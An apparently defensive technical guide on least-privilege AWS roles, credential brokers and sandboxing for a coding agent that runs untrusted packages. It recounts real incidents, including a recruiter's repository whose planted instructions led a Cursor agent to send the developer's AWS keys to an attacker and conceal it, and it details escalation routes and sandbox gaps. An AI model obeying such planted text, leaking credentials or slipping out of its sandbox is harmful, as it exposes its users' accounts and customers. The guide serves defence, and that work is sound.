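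If the credentials include permission to start instances, a program on the agent's machine can start a second instance in the same account, running software of the attacker's choice. The second instance may have none of the first one's network limits, and it keeps running after the engineer deletes the first. If it has a role, it also keeps receiving new credentials.

### A careless policy

Suppose the engineer was in a hurry and gave the role four permissions:

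- read every file in the company's S3 storage
- read every secret in Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys
- start EC2 instances and pass any role to them
- call any model on Bedrock

Each has an innocent explanation. The agent has to fetch archives, call a model and read the repository token from Secrets Manager, and it might need a second machine for a large build.

An attacker can do serious damage with the first two permissions alone, since they give access to customer files, backups and passwords. Storage often also contains credentials. For example, Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure from written descriptions, records what it has built in a state file. This file can include passwords, and many companies keep it in S3.

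Attackers look for credentials that can call a model because the victim pays for the calls, although this use looks like the most harmless of the four. In late October 2026, an autonomous attacking agent began a two-week campaign against the AI company Perplexity. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the agent sought AWS credentials or service tokens that could call two of the latest frontier models through Bedrock. It failed at Perplexity, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

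Attackers also check quickly whether stolen credentials can call a model. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who took 53 decoy AWS credentials over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried to call the cheapest generative model on Bedrock, presumably to find out whether the credentials worked. Attackers can also call models outside the region where the company's machines are. In a scenario AWS published for investigators, an intruder takes an instance's credentials from the metadata service and uses them for Bedrock in other regions.

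### Trust policies and role passing

A role's trust policy can accept a person, another role, an AWS service such as EC2, or another company's account.

A program acting under one role can switch to a second role if the second role's trust policy permits it. When both roles are in the same account and the trust policy names the first role, the first role needs no matching permission. Similarly, an S3 bucket can have its own policy that grants access to a particular role. An engineer who reads only the agent's policy will miss both kinds of access.

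Role passing is less direct. When someone starts an EC2 instance with a role attached, AWS checks whether the caller may start instances, whether the caller may pass that role, and whether the role's trust policy lets EC2 assume it. AWS doesn't check whether the role has more permissions than the caller.

The careless policy lets the agent's role pass any role. As in AWS's example of Alice, an attacker's test script can therefore start an instance with an administrator role attached, provided that role trusts EC2, and choose software for the instance that collects the role's credentials.

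The trust policy limits this. An EC2 instance can't use a role that trusts only Lambda, AWS's service for running short functions. But an older company account may have dozens of roles made for EC2 instances, and the attacker needs only one with broad permissions.

### How far the careless policy reaches

It helps to draw this as a graph. Each identity is a point, and an arrow runs from one identity to another if whoever controls the first can get control of the second. The arrow may stand for a password in a readable secret, a role that the first identity can pass, or a trust policy that accepts it. Start from the agent's role, follow every arrow, and repeat from each new point until no new ones appear. If R is the set of identities reached this way, and P(r) is the set of things identity r can do, then

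what the attacker can do = the union of P(r) over every r in R

The agent's own policy describes at most P(agent's role), which is one term of that union. The following table shows the graph for a fictional but typical company.

| What the attacker reaches | How | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role | A hostile test runs on the instance | The four permissions above |
| A database login | The password is in Secrets Manager | Customer records, if the network allows a connection |
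| A GitHub account | Its token is in Secrets Manager | Changes to the company's source code |
| The deployment role | It trusts the company's GitHub workflows, which the attacker can now edit | Changes to the software in production |
| A maintenance role | The attacker passes it to a new instance | New users and new policies, so full control of the account |
| A role in a customer's account | It trusts the company's account | The customer's files |

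The attacker can eventually query a database, change source code and create a user, although the engineer's policy doesn't permit any of these actions.

Removing the permission to pass roles would keep the attacker from reaching the maintenance role, but they could still use the GitHub token to reach the deployment role. If the deployment role can edit IAM policies, as such roles often can, the attacker gains control of the account anyway. The engineer would also have to remove the access to other people's secrets.

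A real graph may be smaller than this. A role can't read files and secrets encrypted with a separate key unless it has permission to use that key, and explicit denials can remove other arrows. The attacker also has to find the route, though a script can read secrets and list roles quickly.

Attackers do follow routes like these. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes an intrusion that Wiz investigated in autumn 2026, in which the attacker used an AI attack framework. The attacker used stolen code-hosting credentials to access private repositories, then created branches whose automated workflows the cloud account trusted, and used those workflows to collect secrets and Terraform state.

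In parallel, the same operator started from one application's token in a Kubernetes cluster. The token allowed the operator to create privileged pods and use one to collect every service token on its node. One of these tokens belonged to a certificate manager that could read the deployment software's secrets, which led to administrator rights over the cluster. Someone reviewing the certificate manager's permissions might not have noticed that they could lead to those rights.

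The cloud security company Sysdig described another case, in which attackers found AWS keys in public S3 buckets by searching for bucket names typical of AI tools. According to Sysdig, the keys belonged to a user with AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy, which the attackers used to survey secrets, storage and functions. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that they were running code in Lambda eight minutes after the theft. They must have had other permissions by then, because ReadOnlyAccess doesn't allow anyone to run a function.

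*AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) describes attackers who gained administrator rights in under ten minutes and compromised 19 AWS identities. They also called models through Bedrock and started a GPU machine that would have cost the victim $23,600 a month.

eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports attacks that reached production secrets even though other requests failed, so a log full of refused requests doesn't mean an attack failed.

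### A default role that covered the whole account

The engineer in the example wrote her own careless policy, but a tool can also write one for its users. AWS offers a starter toolkit for Bedrock AgentCore, its hosting service for agents. One command sets up the agent, a memory store, a repository for its container image and an IAM role. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined that role in a study published in 2026 and found that its permissions applied to resources across the whole account:

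| Default permission | What it covered | What an attacker could do from one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Every agent's memory store | Read or falsify other agents' stored conversations |
| Code interpreters | Every interpreter | Run code under the interpreter's own role |
| Container images | Every image repository, including those unrelated to agents | Download source code and internal files |
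| Agent runtimes | Every agent | Start an agent with stronger permissions |

To read another agent's memory, the attacker still had to know its identifier, which ends in a string of random-looking characters. The researchers used the agent's role to download the other agent's container image and found the identifier in a settings file inside it. They could then read the other agent's conversation history or plant false entries in it. Permission to download images and permission to access memory don't look especially dangerous alone, but the first exposed the identifier needed to use the second.

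Each code interpreter runs code under its own role, so an agent that can use every interpreter can use the permissions of the most privileged one. This is effectively role passing, but an auditor who searched the policy only for permission to pass roles would miss it.

Unit 42 reported its findings in November 2025. AWS agreed that the automatic roles don't follow least privilege and told the researchers that the roles "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to the documentation that they are for development and testing. Developers who chose the toolkit to avoid writing a policy must still decide whether to follow that warning. Even if they use the roles only for testing, a test agent could reach production agents in the same account.

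In October 2026, the security company Zenity published an attack that started with a single chat message. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone who could chat with one publicly accessible agent could make it reveal its AWS credentials. An attacker could then use these to access every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including the agents' source code, private conversations and stored API keys.

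AWS made the first step harder in February and, according to Zenity, narrowed the default role sometime between June and the end of September. AWS doesn't consider the problem a vulnerability. Companies that used the toolkit earlier should check their existing roles, because a new default doesn't necessarily change them.

*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a similar problem on Google Cloud's AI platform, where a single edit permission was enough to create a rogue agent, and one compromised agent could take over all the others in its project.

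### A key that outlasts the machine

*The Take-Home Test* (2026), by the cloud security company Mitiga, describes what can happen when an agent finds a permanent key instead of temporary credentials, which expire. Mitiga presents the case as a real incident but names neither the victim nor the attacker.

A fake recruiter sent a developer a coding test. The repository contained a plausible web application and no malware, but its rules files, hidden README comments and an MCP tool description contained instructions for AI agents. The developer opened it in Cursor, with the terminal and MCP tools enabled and commands running without approval, and asked how to run the project locally.

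Within half a minute of reading the planted instructions, the agent had opened the developer's AWS credentials file. It looked up which AWS identity the key belonged to and which Kubernetes clusters the developer had, listed the infrastructure that Terraform managed, and searched the project for more secrets. It sent what it had found to the attacker's MCP server 1 minute and 51 seconds after reading the instructions. The tool's description presented this as a check of the local environment, and the planted text included an instruction not to mention it.

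The security software on the developer's machine raised no alert. Developers routinely read configuration files and run AWS commands, so every step before the final transfer looked like normal work.

The most valuable thing the agent sent was a long-lived access key for a service account that built and deployed the company's software. The key gave access to storage, databases, secrets and internal repositories. AWS would have kept accepting it until somebody disabled it, even if the developer's computer had been cleaned or replaced.

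Mitiga also lists ways an attacker could extend that access, such as creating new users and keys or passing roles, but these work only if the key's owner has the necessary permissions. The published timeline ends when the attacker exfiltrates the data, so it doesn't show whether the attacker tried any of them.

*Tales from the cloud trenches the attacker doth persist too much*, from Datadog Security Labs, describes another intruder who did take steps of this kind, using an exposed long-term key. The key belonged to a user in a company's management account, which controls all the company's other AWS accounts. The intruder created new single sign-on users and set up infrastructure for regaining access, so disabling the original key would no longer have shut them out. They also disabled security-relevant services across the organisation.

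Mitiga's case is closer to the engineer's situation than the attack on Cline is, because a stranger's repository led an agent straight to cloud credentials. The main difference is that the key was in a file on a developer's computer and didn't come from an instance's role. If the engineer has left her own permanent key on the instance, the same attack could take it, and deleting the instance in the morning wouldn't disable the key.

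### Roles that trust another company

Some arrows in the graph connect AWS accounts owned by different companies. For example, a data-processing supplier may need to work on files in its customers' accounts. Each customer creates a role with a trust policy that allows the supplier's account to assume it. The policy usually also requires an External ID, a value that the supplier must include in its request. This prevents one customer from tricking the supplier into accessing another customer's account.

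*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attacker who had keys from an AWS account associated with one such supplier, Qubole. Between October 14 and 26, 2026, the attacker used them to assume roles in several customers' accounts. Every request that Wiz attributed to the attacker included an External ID, and every one succeeded. The External ID isn't designed to stop someone who has the supplier's keys and knows the ID.

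Inside the customers' accounts, the attacker listed storage, databases and roles, then collected credentials from Secrets Manager, from a second AWS store for settings, and from the environment variables of Lambda functions. These included keys for other AWS accounts and for two login services, Microsoft's Entra ID and Okta. The attacker used a tool called TruffleHog to test which credentials still worked. The attacker also downloaded files from whatever buckets each role could read, sometimes copying whole buckets.

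In most of the affected environments that Wiz examined, the attacker's requests were the only ones from the supplier's account that month. The customers had apparently stopped using the integration without deleting its role.

The Qubole case is relevant because an attacker can start the same kind of attack from a coding agent's role, though no evidence connects the case with a hijacked agent. If the engineer's company is a supplier, and her agent's role can pass or assume a role that customers trust, a hostile package could reach those customers' files even if her own account held no copy of them.

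### How fast automated misuse is

CyberStrikeAI is one of several frameworks attackers use to run AI agents against other people's systems. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs a 16-day intrusion that used CyberStrikeAI and involved eight AWS identities in four accounts. As in the Qubole case, there is no evidence that the attacker got in through a hijacked coding agent.

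The burst in the title, 56 calls in a seventh of a second, works out at almost 400 calls a second. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, a rule for spotting intruders who are exploring an account, flags more than five different calls in ten seconds. A language model can't generate 56 calls one by one that quickly, so the software was probably running a prepared batch. A hostile test script could run the same batch without any AI.

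An attacking agent is slower when it has to decide what to do next, but still fast by human standards. In *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, Faisal (2026) reports that AWS watched one attack a decoy MCP server. The agent read the list of tools and, 348 milliseconds later, picked the one that supplied cloud credentials. Within ten seconds it had tested the decoy credentials. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about one every eight seconds, including mapping storage and users and scheduling jobs to keep its access.

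If an attacker like this gets the carelessly configured role's credentials, they could copy the secrets before the engineer opens the first alert. She could still prevent much of the later damage. The CyberStrikeAI intrusion lasted 16 days, and even an attacker who copies a database password in the first second needs time to find the database and extract the records.

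## How should the role be designed?

The careless policy let one hostile test script take over the company's account. The engineer can prevent most of that damage before the first package arrives. She may not need a role at all, and if she does, she decides what it allows, which account it belongs to and who issues its credentials.

### Does the machine need a role?

Her job uses AWS to fetch archives, store reports and, if the model runs on Bedrock, call the model. A trusted script on another machine can copy a package onto the instance before the agent starts and collect the report afterwards, so that the instance never contacts S3.

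If the instance has to move files itself, the script can give it presigned links. Each is a signed web address that permits one action on one file until the link expires. A hostile program that finds the links for package 57 can download that package, which it already has, and replace the package's report. It can't list the bucket or open any other file.

An agent makes hundreds of model calls, each dependent on the last, so the engineer can't make them in advance. But the instance needs no role if she runs the agent's own software on a different machine and sends only its shell commands to the instance, or if she routes the model calls through a proxy that adds the credentials.

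Many coding jobs don't need an IAM role. For example, an agent can fix failing tests by editing files and running programs, which requires no AWS permissions unless the tests use AWS services.

An instance launched with the role field blank can still have credentials available. Systems Manager can pass it a management role if the account has that option turned on, and the engineer's own keys may be in the home directory.

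### An account with nothing else in it

If the machine does need a role, the engineer can create it in a separate AWS account that contains only copies of the packages, storage for the reports, and the agent's machines.

Within one account, a narrow policy on the role may not be enough to limit the agent's access. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that AWS adds together what the role's policy allows and what the resource's policy allows. If somebody once opened a bucket to everyone in the company's main account, an agent's role in that account can read the bucket too. When the role and the bucket are in different accounts, both policies have to allow the request, so an old bucket policy can't give the agent access by itself.

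A separate account also limits the damage from mistakes. The default roles in AWS's AgentCore toolkit covered every agent in the account, which matters much less if the account has only one agent. An attacker who can pass any role to a new instance gains little if no other role in the account trusts EC2.

Separating the agent's account from production fails if a role in the production account trusts the agent's account, so the engineer has to check for such roles. The company still pays for whatever the agent's account spends. The agent's account should be an ordinary member of the company's AWS organisation, because the organisation-wide limits called service control policies affect only member accounts and wouldn't restrict an agent in the management account.

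### Every permission counts as used

"You must assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements," AWS wrote in a 2026 guide to agents that use MCP. For an ordinary application, a reviewer can read the source code, list the AWS calls it makes and grant only those. An agent chooses its calls while it runs, so a reviewer can see from its code which tools it has but not how it will use them. AWS therefore advises setting permissions by how much damage the owner could accept, not only by the intended task.

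AWS gives the example of a developer whose administrator role can delete any file in S3. That access may be reasonable for a person who knows which files belong to production. An agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds, and it may misread the request, reason badly, follow planted instructions or use a compromised tool.

The principle applies even more strictly to the engineer's machine. A hostile test script can use the role without involving the model, so a model with better judgement wouldn't make a broad role safe.

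AWS advises read-only access where the job allows it, but that can still expose a lot of data. The sample code in the same guide limits an agent with ReadOnlyAccess, a policy that AWS maintains for its customers. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026), which tracks changes to such policies, lists 3,061 actions in the version of October 30. They include reading any file in S3, any table in DynamoDB (an AWS database), settings in Parameter Store and the environment variables of Lambda functions, where companies often keep credentials. An agent with all these permissions can copy a customer database even though it can't delete it.

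### How the policies combine

Several kinds of policy can apply to one request:

| Policy | Where the company attaches it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | The role | Grants permissions |
| Permission boundary | The role | Caps what the identity policy can grant |
| Session policy | One set of temporary credentials | Narrows those credentials only |
| Service control policy | An account or group of accounts | Caps every identity in those accounts |
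| Resource control policy | An account or group of accounts | Caps access to resources there, even for outside callers |
| Resource policy | A bucket, encryption key or other resource | Can grant access by itself within one account |

AWS (2025) describes how its software evaluates them. It first looks for an explicit denial in any of the policies, and one is enough to refuse the request. It then checks that each cap allows the action and that something grants it. If no resource policy is involved, the result is

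allowed = (identity ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ service control ∩ resource control) − explicit denials

where ∩ means that an action has to appear in both sets. If the company hasn't set a particular cap, that term drops out.

Caps on the role's permissions are most useful when somebody later makes a mistake. Suppose a colleague gives the agent's role permission to read every secret while fixing an urgent problem, then forgets to remove it. If the role's permissions boundary doesn't include Secrets Manager, AWS still denies the agent's requests to read secrets. The boundary only helps if the agent can't change it, so the role should have no permission to edit IAM settings.

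AWS notes that a permissions boundary restricts every use of a role. If a developer lets an agent use her everyday role, a boundary tight enough for the agent will also restrict her own work. A boundary works better on a role that only agents use.

Resource policies are the exception to the formula. The role's caps may not apply when a bucket in the same account grants access directly, and it depends on how the bucket policy identifies the caller:

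| The bucket policy grants access to | Does a boundary or session policy that omits the action stop it? |
|---|---|
| The role | Yes |
| One particular session of the role | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that picks out the role | No |

In all three cases, an action can succeed even if the role's own policy doesn't allow it, unless one of the two organisation-wide caps or an explicit denial blocks it. Leaving an action out of the role's policy may therefore not block it, so an engineer who wants a firm limit should explicitly deny everything outside her short list.

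### The careless policy, corrected

The careless policy had four permissions, yet it omitted one that the job needs, which is permission to store the reports. The corrected version looks like this:

| Careless permission | Replacement | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file in S3 | Read the folder containing the 200 archives | Copy those packages |
| Read every secret | None, because a trusted script downloads the packages beforehand and keeps the repository token | Read no secrets |
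| Start instances and pass any role | None, because the engineer picks a large enough machine at the start | Start no instances |
| Call any model on Bedrock | Call one named model | Run up a bill for that model |
| (Missing) | Add new files to the reports folder, without reading, replacing or deleting old ones | Store false reports for packages the agent hasn't finished |

The engineer should add two explicit denials. The first blocks access to every S3 file outside the two folders, in case a bucket policy grants it. The second blocks switching to another role, because the other role's trust policy alone can allow the switch if both roles are in the same account.

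The archives come from public sources, so a thief gains little by copying them. If some of the 200 packages were private, one hostile package could copy the others, and the engineer would need to separate them.

Permission to write a file in S3 normally includes permission to replace an existing file of the same name. To protect old reports, a bucket policy can require each upload to fail if the name is taken. The hostile third package then can't alter the reports on packages 1 and 2. It could still store a false report for package 57 before the agent gets there, but the agent's own upload would then fail, and the engineer could investigate.

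The bill is harder to limit with a policy, because IAM allows or denies each call but doesn't count calls. Suppose the account's quota allows a million tokens a minute and a million tokens cost $10. An attacker could then spend $4,800 in eight hours with a permission that looks reasonable. In December 2026 AWS previewed Bedrock Gateway, which KBY Technologies describes as the most concrete of the new controls. It lets a company set a dollar limit for a user, group or IAM role. Once the limit is used up, it blocks requests before they reach a model. The preview isn't open to every account. If all 200 packages share one role, one hostile package could use up the budget and stop the checks on the rest.

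The engineer can also make the permissions expire. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* suggests conditions on the time of a request, the region it goes to and the tags on the resource. If the job should finish by 8 a.m., the policy can deny every request after that, even if she forgets to delete the machine.

### A limit that hostile code can leave out

The corrected role still lets package 3 act on files that belong to the other 199 packages. A session policy can narrow a set of credentials to a single package, but whether that solves the problem depends on who requests the policy.

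For companies that write their own agents, AWS recommends that the agent request temporary credentials from the Security Token Service (STS) each time it uses a tool. The agent specifies a role and attaches a session policy that limits the credentials to what the tool needs. AWS calls this "the strongest enforcement model" and says the pattern also works on EC2.

Suppose the engineer's instance has a role whose main permission is to assume a second role, which can read all the archives and write all the reports. The agent's software starts on package 3:

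1. It gets the instance role's credentials from the metadata service.
2. It asks STS for the second role, with a session policy that covers only package 3.
3. It receives narrow credentials and uses them to fetch the archive.
4. It runs the package's tests, and one of them is hostile.
5. The hostile test gets the instance role's credentials from the metadata service, just as the agent did.
6. It asks STS for the second role and leaves out the session policy.

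AWS treats a session policy as optional, so the last request succeeds. If I is what the instance role allows, D is what the second role allows and S is the session policy, then

the agent's own calls can do D ∩ S

the hostile test can do I ∪ D

where ∪ means everything in either set. However narrow the engineer makes S, it has no effect on the second line. AWS's own principle leads to the same answer, because the instance role has permission to assume the second role without a session policy, and she has to assume that something will use it.

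AWS's advice works for an agent that has no shell and runs no code from the repository. All of the agent's tools are then the company's own code, which always attaches the policy, and planted text can't make that code skip the step. This protection fails once untrusted code can run on the machine and reach the metadata service.

### A credential broker

The fix is to have something outside the agent's machine request the credentials. A credential broker is a service that holds the stronger credentials and issues narrow ones, or makes approved calls itself. For the 200 packages it could work as follows:

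1. The broker runs on a machine that never opens a package. Only the broker's role may assume the role that can reach the files.
2. It takes the next package from the engineer's list and asks STS for credentials with a session policy covering that package's archive and report.
3. It starts a fresh instance with no role and passes it the narrow credentials.
4. The agent fetches the archive, does its work and stores the report.
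5. The broker deletes the instance and moves on to the next package.

A hostile test can still steal the credentials on its own instance, but they only allow it to read the archive that contained it and write one report, which it could have falsified anyway. AWS applies the session policy to every request made with these credentials, and the attacker has no broader credentials that could be used to obtain new ones without that policy.

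AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. A broker that runs under a role can get credentials for at most an hour at a time, because AWS limits sessions in which one role assumes another. The broker has to renew the credentials during a longer build, and it should stop renewing them when the package reaches its time limit.

The broker has to decide the scope itself. If it grants whatever access the agent's machine requests, a hostile test can request access to all 200 packages. The broker also shouldn't copy package names into the session policy. An asterisk in an IAM policy matches any text, so an attacker could choose a package name that covers other people's files. Numbering the packages from 1 to 200 avoids this.

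Some hosting platforms already issue credentials in a similar way. *How OIDC workload identity works* (Allam, 2026) describes platforms that give running code a signed token, valid for minutes, which other services accept in place of a permanent key. Allam is the chief technology officer of Trigger.dev, which offers this feature, but he makes a good point about agents. When an agent prints a key while fixing a problem, the key enters the prompt, goes to the model provider and stays in the session's log. A short-lived token would also stay in the log, but it would soon expire.

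AWS's preview of identities for agents also uses an outside issuer. According to 林, it builds on SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. If STS checks only the program's environment as a whole, a hostile test running beside the agent would presumably pass the check too. KBY Technologies says more generally that an agent under a broad role has all of that role's permissions "whatever label its identity carries".

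### Tying credentials to the machine

An engineer who keeps an ordinary instance role can at least make its credentials hard to use from anywhere else. Every EC2 instance belongs to a virtual private cloud (VPC), which is the customer's private network within AWS. When the metadata service delivers a role's credentials, AWS records the instance's VPC and its main private address. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* shows how a policy can compare these with the origin of each request:

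- deny the request if it comes from a different VPC
- deny the request if it comes from a different private address

The policy needs both lines to tie the credentials to one machine. Two unrelated networks can use the same private addresses, so checking the address alone isn't enough. If the policy checked only the VPC, an attacker could use the credentials from another machine in the same network.

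AWS receives the VPC and private address of a request only if the request arrives through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between the customer's network and an AWS service. A request over the public internet has neither value, so the comparison fails and AWS refuses it, even if it came from the right instance. If an engineer adds the policy without setting up endpoints, AWS will refuse her own agent's requests.

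The policy also needs an exception for calls that AWS services make on a customer's behalf, such as when S3 calls the encryption service to decrypt a file, because those calls don't come from the instance. Starting an instance with an encrypted disk needs another exception. A company may also exempt roles with a particular tag, or services that have no endpoint. Tenable's *A New Incentive for Using AWS VPC Endpoints* lists CloudFront, AWS's content delivery service, as one service without an endpoint. It adds that endpoints cost money and may not suit calls to other regions.

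Each exception also gives a thief a way around the condition. One of AWS's examples exempts all calls to IAM. If a stolen role could create users, the thief could create one from anywhere, and the condition wouldn't apply to the new user's keys.

The policy also doesn't cover credentials for a second role, because it applies only to credentials that EC2 delivered to an instance. If a hostile program uses those to assume another role, STS issues the new credentials, so by AWS's definitions they shouldn't carry the recorded address. This is another reason to deny role switching. A broker also can't rely on the recorded values for the credentials it issues, but it can put a fixed VPC and address into each session policy instead.

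Tenable, a security company, thinks applying these conditions to a whole AWS account is probably too bold. It suggests applying them instead to individual roles whose instances are sure to use VPC endpoints. The engineer's role is a good candidate because it uses only S3 and Bedrock.

These conditions make a copied key much less useful, but they don't restrict a hostile program that stays on the instance. Its requests come from the right VPC and address, and an attacker elsewhere can relay requests through it, so every harm in the table of remaining harms is still possible from that machine.

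### Marking an agent's calls

A developer who lets an agent use her own role may want to restrict the agent without restricting herself. AWS supports this for its managed MCP servers, which launched in preview in late 2025. One of them can call more than 15,000 AWS operations. The agent sends a signed request to the server, which forwards it under the caller's identity with two markers added. One records that the call came through a managed MCP server, and the other names the server.

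A policy can then allow the role to delete files but deny deletion for marked calls. AWS adds the markers, so the caller can't remove them. This makes them more reliable than the calling program's name, which AWS warns against using as protection because any caller can change it. A company that runs its own MCP server can add similar markers when the server assumes a role, but it then has to trust that nobody has altered the server.

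Coding agents usually also have a shell. If the agent runs AWS's command-line tool there, the request goes directly to S3 instead of through an MCP server, so it has no marker. The denial doesn't apply, and AWS deletes the file. AWS acknowledges this and tells customers to rely on narrow roles and organisation-wide permission caps for such calls, or to remove the shell from agents that don't need it.

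Reversing the rule so that the role works only through a managed MCP server would block the command-line tool. But a hostile test with the role's credentials can also sign a request to the MCP server. The marker identifies only the route a request took, not whether the agent or a stranger's program sent it.

Steele's proposal to recognise agents' calls by their session IDs has a similar limit. He assumes that agents don't try to hide, which is reasonable for Claude Code or Codex, but a hostile script can clear the environment variables that hold those IDs before it makes a request.

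### What if nobody knows what the agent will need?

One objection to a narrow role is that an agent is useful because it works out the steps itself. If AWS is right that nobody can predict an agent's calls, nobody can write the correct policy in advance, and a policy that is too narrow will stop an unattended job.

This is less of a problem for the 200 packages, because few of the agent's unpredictable shell commands need AWS. The engineer can't foresee which files the agent will open in package 57, but she knows it has no reason to read a customer database. The objection is much stronger for an agent that investigates failures in a company's cloud systems, since it may need to look at almost any service.

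One option is to base the role's permissions on past use. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can read CloudTrail, the account's activity log, and generate a policy from the actions a role has used. This is good at finding permissions that nobody needs, but it may miss a rare but legitimate action. By default, CloudTrail also doesn't record individual file reads in S3, which are most of what the engineer's role does. And if one of the packages was hostile during the trial run, the log includes the attacker's actions, so the generated policy could allow them. The engineer should make the trial run with packages she trusts and remove any permissions she can't explain from the generated policy.

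AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns against granting an agent access after each refused request without finding out whether the request made sense. Permissions then accumulate in steps too small for any single review to catch. A refusal may also be the first sign that a hostile package is exploring the account, in which case an engineer who grants the missing permission without checking gives the attacker the access they need. AWS recommends reviewing agents' permissions every quarter, because an annual review designed for human staff may be too slow.

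The engineer can also divide the job into stages with different permissions:

| Stage | Does it run a stranger's code? | AWS permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Download the packages | No | Read the repository token, store archives |
| Read the code | No | Read one archive, call one model |
| Build and test | Yes | None |
| Store the report | No | Write one report |

The code most likely to be hostile then runs where there are no credentials to steal. This works only if the stages use separate machines, or if a broker issues each stage's credentials and removes them before the next stage begins. Putting four roles on one instance would be no safer than using one broad role, since a hostile test could use any of them. The engineer must also treat the test results as untrusted text when a later stage reads them.

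For rare needs, a person can approve extra access. AWS suggests a workflow that grants a permission for one operation and withdraws it automatically afterwards. The approval has to be enforced outside the agent's machine, for example in the broker, or hostile code could bypass it. It should also be specific, because if an engineer approves wider permissions for the whole instance for ten minutes, every program on the instance has them for that time. It is safer for the broker to carry out the approved operation itself and return only the result.

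Routine approval works badly because people stop reading the prompts. An engineer who gets one request a night is more likely to read it carefully than one who gets 200. If the engineer is asleep when a request arrives, the broker can leave the affected package unfinished and let the agent continue with the next, which delays one report by a few hours.

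## How should the machine be isolated?

A narrow role limits what stolen credentials can do, while isolation determines whether a stranger's program can get any credentials and what else it can reach. There are four separate questions for the machine that runs the engineer's 200 packages: whether hostile code can reach the credentials, other projects, the host (the machine underneath the isolated environment), and the internet.

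An environment can do well on one of the four questions and badly on another. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore runs code in small virtual machines that are hard to break out of, but it also gives that code the credentials of any role attached to those machines. An engineer who hears that a product "runs in a sandbox" still has to ask all four.

### Four kinds of boundary

A process sandbox uses operating system controls to limit which files and network addresses a program, and anything it starts, can access. A container separates the program from the rest of the machine more fully. Sandboxes and containers both use the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let hostile code escape. A microVM and a separate EC2 instance each have their own kernel.

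The table shows what hostile code can normally reach from each.

| Boundary | Credentials | Other projects | The host | The internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Yes, unless its rules block the metadata service and credential files | Often readable, because the projects share a disk | Permitted files, or more through a kernel flaw | Only what its rules allow |
| Container | Depends on its network mode, the hop limit and what someone passes in | No, if each project has its own container and no shared folders | Only through a kernel flaw or careless settings | Yes, by default in Docker |
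| MicroVM | Any that someone passes in, and the host's role if the host forwards the request | No, if each project has its own microVM | Only through a flaw in the virtualisation software | Only if someone connects it |
| Separate instance | Yes, if it has a role | No, if each project has its own instance | Only through a flaw in AWS's virtualisation | Usually, until the customer restricts it |

A stronger isolation boundary mainly protects the host. Whether code inside it can reach credentials or the internet depends on the environment's configuration, and a hostile test that can already read the role's credentials doesn't need to break out.

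Other options fall between a container and a virtual machine. gVisor intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself, so hostile code has to defeat gVisor before it can attack the real kernel. Firecracker, the microVM software behind AWS Lambda, starts a machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. Anthropic describes both in its deployment guide and warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the virtualisation software.

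### Sandboxes that come with the agent

Claude Code can run shell commands in a process sandbox, which is off by default. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no direct network access, even to the metadata service, and has to go through a proxy that checks each destination against a list.

Several of the Claude Code sandbox's defaults make it a poor fit for the 200 packages. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole disk, including credential files, unless the user blocks them. If a program the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. It may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and in the mode that skips permission prompts it does so without asking. In that mode the proxy also permits destinations that aren't on the list, unless the user has set a strict list. The user can close each of these gaps by changing the settings.

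MCP servers and hooks are a larger gap, because they run outside this sandbox with the user's full access and a hostile project's settings can start them. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore says the shell sandbox isn't sufficient for fully unattended runs. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's "sandbox runtime", which applies the same operating-system controls to everything Claude Code starts.

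The runtime has two limitations that matter for a batch. By default, it blocks writes to only some of the files from which Claude Code loads its configuration. Unless the user blocks the rest, a hostile test may be able to add a hook or MCP server that runs outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. On Linux, the runtime also makes its list of protected files only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect projects that the session downloads later. If the agent unpacks 200 packages during one session, a test in package 3 could plant a hook in the folder for package 57. Using a separate session and a separate disk for each package would prevent that.

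Codex has stricter defaults. On the user's own machine, it runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits writes to the project and temporary folders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional proxy that can open the network to chosen sites and by default blocks local addresses, such as the metadata service's. If the user opens the network without turning on the proxy, commands can connect anywhere.

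### Keeping programs away from the metadata service

On EC2, the most thorough option is to disable the metadata service. No program on the instance can then get the role's credentials from it, even with root (full administrator) rights. Turning the service back on requires a request to AWS, so an attacker with root access would also need AWS credentials that permit the change. A company can forbid the change with an IAM policy or a service control policy.

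Disabling the service breaks all software that relies on it, including AWS's own libraries when they use the instance's role. Many machine images also need it at startup to collect the login key and startup script. AWS lets the engineer change the setting on a running instance, so they can start the machine, disable the service and only then copy a package onto it. Credentials that a program collected before the service was disabled still work until they expire.

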